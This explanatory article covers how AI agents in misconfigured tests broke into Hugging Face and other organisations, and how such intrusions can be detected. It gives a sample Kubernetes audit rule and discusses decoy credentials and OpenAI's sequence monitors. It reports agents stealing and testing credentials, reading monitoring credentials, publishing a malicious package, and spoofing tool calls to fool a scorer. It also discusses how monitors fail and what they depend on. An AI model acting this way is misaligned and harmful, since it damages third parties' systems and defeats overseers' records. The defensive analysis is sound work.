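The weekend mattered because the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator access in several clusters, or groups of machines, in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that an alert may have gone unanswered over the weekend, though the company doesn't say so.

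OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Once monitoring credentials have leaked, a defender can no longer assume that later records are complete.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by talking to each other, not through a detection rule. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch again. It learned of its own role when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

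Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, the models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest activity, but Anthropic may have noticed the breaches sooner. One model had published a malicious Python package, which ran on 15 systems. A rule that looks for agents among a program's ancestor processes would have missed the package on those systems unless an agent had installed it.

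### Three assumptions that failed

Many rules flag known malware or known hostile addresses. The agents at Hugging Face wrote their own scripts and used public services that many companies allow. Compromised workers received their commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so a rule that flags unfamiliar addresses would have missed this traffic. The script fetched its commands every five seconds, which was more distinctive. A rule can flag such regular requests, but it needs exceptions for legitimate programs that check for updates.

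Other rules depend on an intruder's account or tools looking out of place. The agents logged in with working credentials, including 14 that users had exposed in a public dataset. These logins succeed like any others, so the rules have to check what the account does afterward.

Spreading an intrusion across many agents can also make it harder to detect. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, the busiest day, which would be about 11 per agent if divided evenly among 700 agents. The split was surely uneven, but a rule that counts failed requests from each address could still miss much of the activity. Elastic's correlation rule for coding agents groups alerts by the agent that caused them, which doesn't help when hundreds of agents on other people's machines share the work.

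The agents did have to use the same few accounts and keys inside Hugging Face, so grouping events by account is more promising. Hugging Face runs its programs on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys as "secrets" and can log every request for one. This illustration watches the account of an imaginary dataset worker:

```yaml
title: Dataset worker's account reads another program's secrets
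logsource:
  product: kubernetes
  service: audit
detection:
  worker:
    user.username: 'system:serviceaccount:data:dataset-worker'
  reads_secret:
    verb:
      - 'get'
      - 'list'
      - 'watch'
    objectRef.resource: 'secrets'
  own_secret:
    objectRef.name: 'dataset-worker-settings'
  condition: worker and reads_secret and not own_secret
level: high
```

`worker` matches requests from the worker's account, and `reads_secret` matches any attempt to read or list secrets. `own_secret` exempts the one secret the worker needs. A request to list all secrets doesn't specify a secret, so the exemption doesn't apply and the rule fires.

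The rule doesn't depend on who is using the account or how many agents are involved. OpenAI reports that shortly before midnight on 11 July an agent used a worker's account to read a secret belonging to another tool. If the company collected these logs, a rule like this could have raised an alert then, at least a day before Hugging Face cut off access, though somebody would still have had to respond to it.

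The rule would have missed the first leak that morning, when a server returned its environment variables without any request for a secret. It would also have lost track of the agents once they switched to a stolen key for another account. A company therefore needs a similar rule for every account with valuable access, and each rule must list what that account normally reads.

Decoy credentials, which researchers had already used to test suspect skills, don't require such lists. Almost any attempt to use a decoy is worth an alert, and agents that test every key they find are likely to try one. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems but hasn't published results. Decoys could be less effective when agents share a message board, because one agent that recognised a decoy could warn the others.

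### What each party can see

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the model | The task, the model's reasoning and each tool request, often before another organisation is affected | Most effects on other people's systems |
| The affected organisation | Logins, requests to its clusters and access to its data | The agent's task and reasoning, and at first whose agent it is |
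| An endpoint product on the affected machines | Programs, files and connections on machines that have its sensor | Requests that use a stolen key from elsewhere, and the agent itself, which runs on another computer |

An endpoint product can still detect what an intruder does on a machine. Elastic used Hugging Face's public accounts of the intrusion to match each stage to rules it already sold for credential theft, movement between systems and similar behaviour. The comparison shows that relevant rules existed, but not whether they would have fired on Hugging Face's machines or how many other alerts they would have raised that weekend.

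The fullest record of the attack came from a code sandbox the agents had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the sandbox's logs. Few victims will get such a record, and the figure doesn't show how much of the activity Hugging Face's own monitoring had captured.

Hugging Face used language models to analyse these logs and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. METR had the same trouble with filters until OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. A company that expects to use a model this way should choose and test one before it has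 an incident.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, which made the analysis faster but less reliable. The model once missed a large amount of data for a chart, and it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. METR checked samples by hand but expects that errors remain.

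### When an agent alters its own record

A transcript normally shows which commands an agent ran, even if the model describes them misleadingly. But METR found that at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contained "spoofed" tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but the system ran another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts.

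All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

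Comparing the transcript with system-call events collected outside the agent's container could expose such a substitution. But this requires exact times for individual actions, which METR's transcripts didn't include, so the investigators had to estimate them.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI's main response is software that monitors an agent's whole course of action. It checks the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting), its tool requests and the order of events for signs of cheating, data theft, attempts to get around safeguards and similar behaviour.

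An agent might search the web for a file, find somebody's access key, test the key and post it in a shared folder. Each step could look routine in a hacking test, but together they show that the agent is using a stranger's account and helping other agents do the same. A monitor that reads the whole sequence can be used to trace where the key came from, whereas a rule that checks single commands would need to recognise the key as stolen.

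OpenAI had used such monitoring before July, but mainly on its staff's coding agents and less on research runs like these. It now aims to monitor every run in which a model has tools. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

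That last requirement may matter more than the monitor, because on 27 June responders had identified the test and the message board and still let the run continue. Under the new procedure, they could have continued it only with evidence that the alert was false.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its searches for this behaviour. The agents reached the internet early on 8 July and first read Hugging Face's data early on 11 July, so the claim would hold even if the alert had come two days after they reached the internet.

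OpenAI also tested "auto-review", a Codex mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the second model flagged, or the precision or recall of the sequence monitors.

Because of the pause, some false alerts would interrupt useful experiments. Staff would also have to review them. If a test had 20,000 harmless runs and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, staff would receive 100 alerts, which would take 50 hours to review at 30 minutes each.

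As with skill scanners, a monitor's precision in a test is a poor guide to its precision in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs. One run can contain several such actions, so at most 19 runs (15.6%) were affected. If a monitor caught 90% of affected runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, up to about 77% of its alerts in that test would be correct. At a company where only 10 sessions in 10,000 were affected, fewer than 2% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

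The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down what they intend. METR found that the agents tried to disguise their tool calls but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents had not learned to expect anyone to check them.
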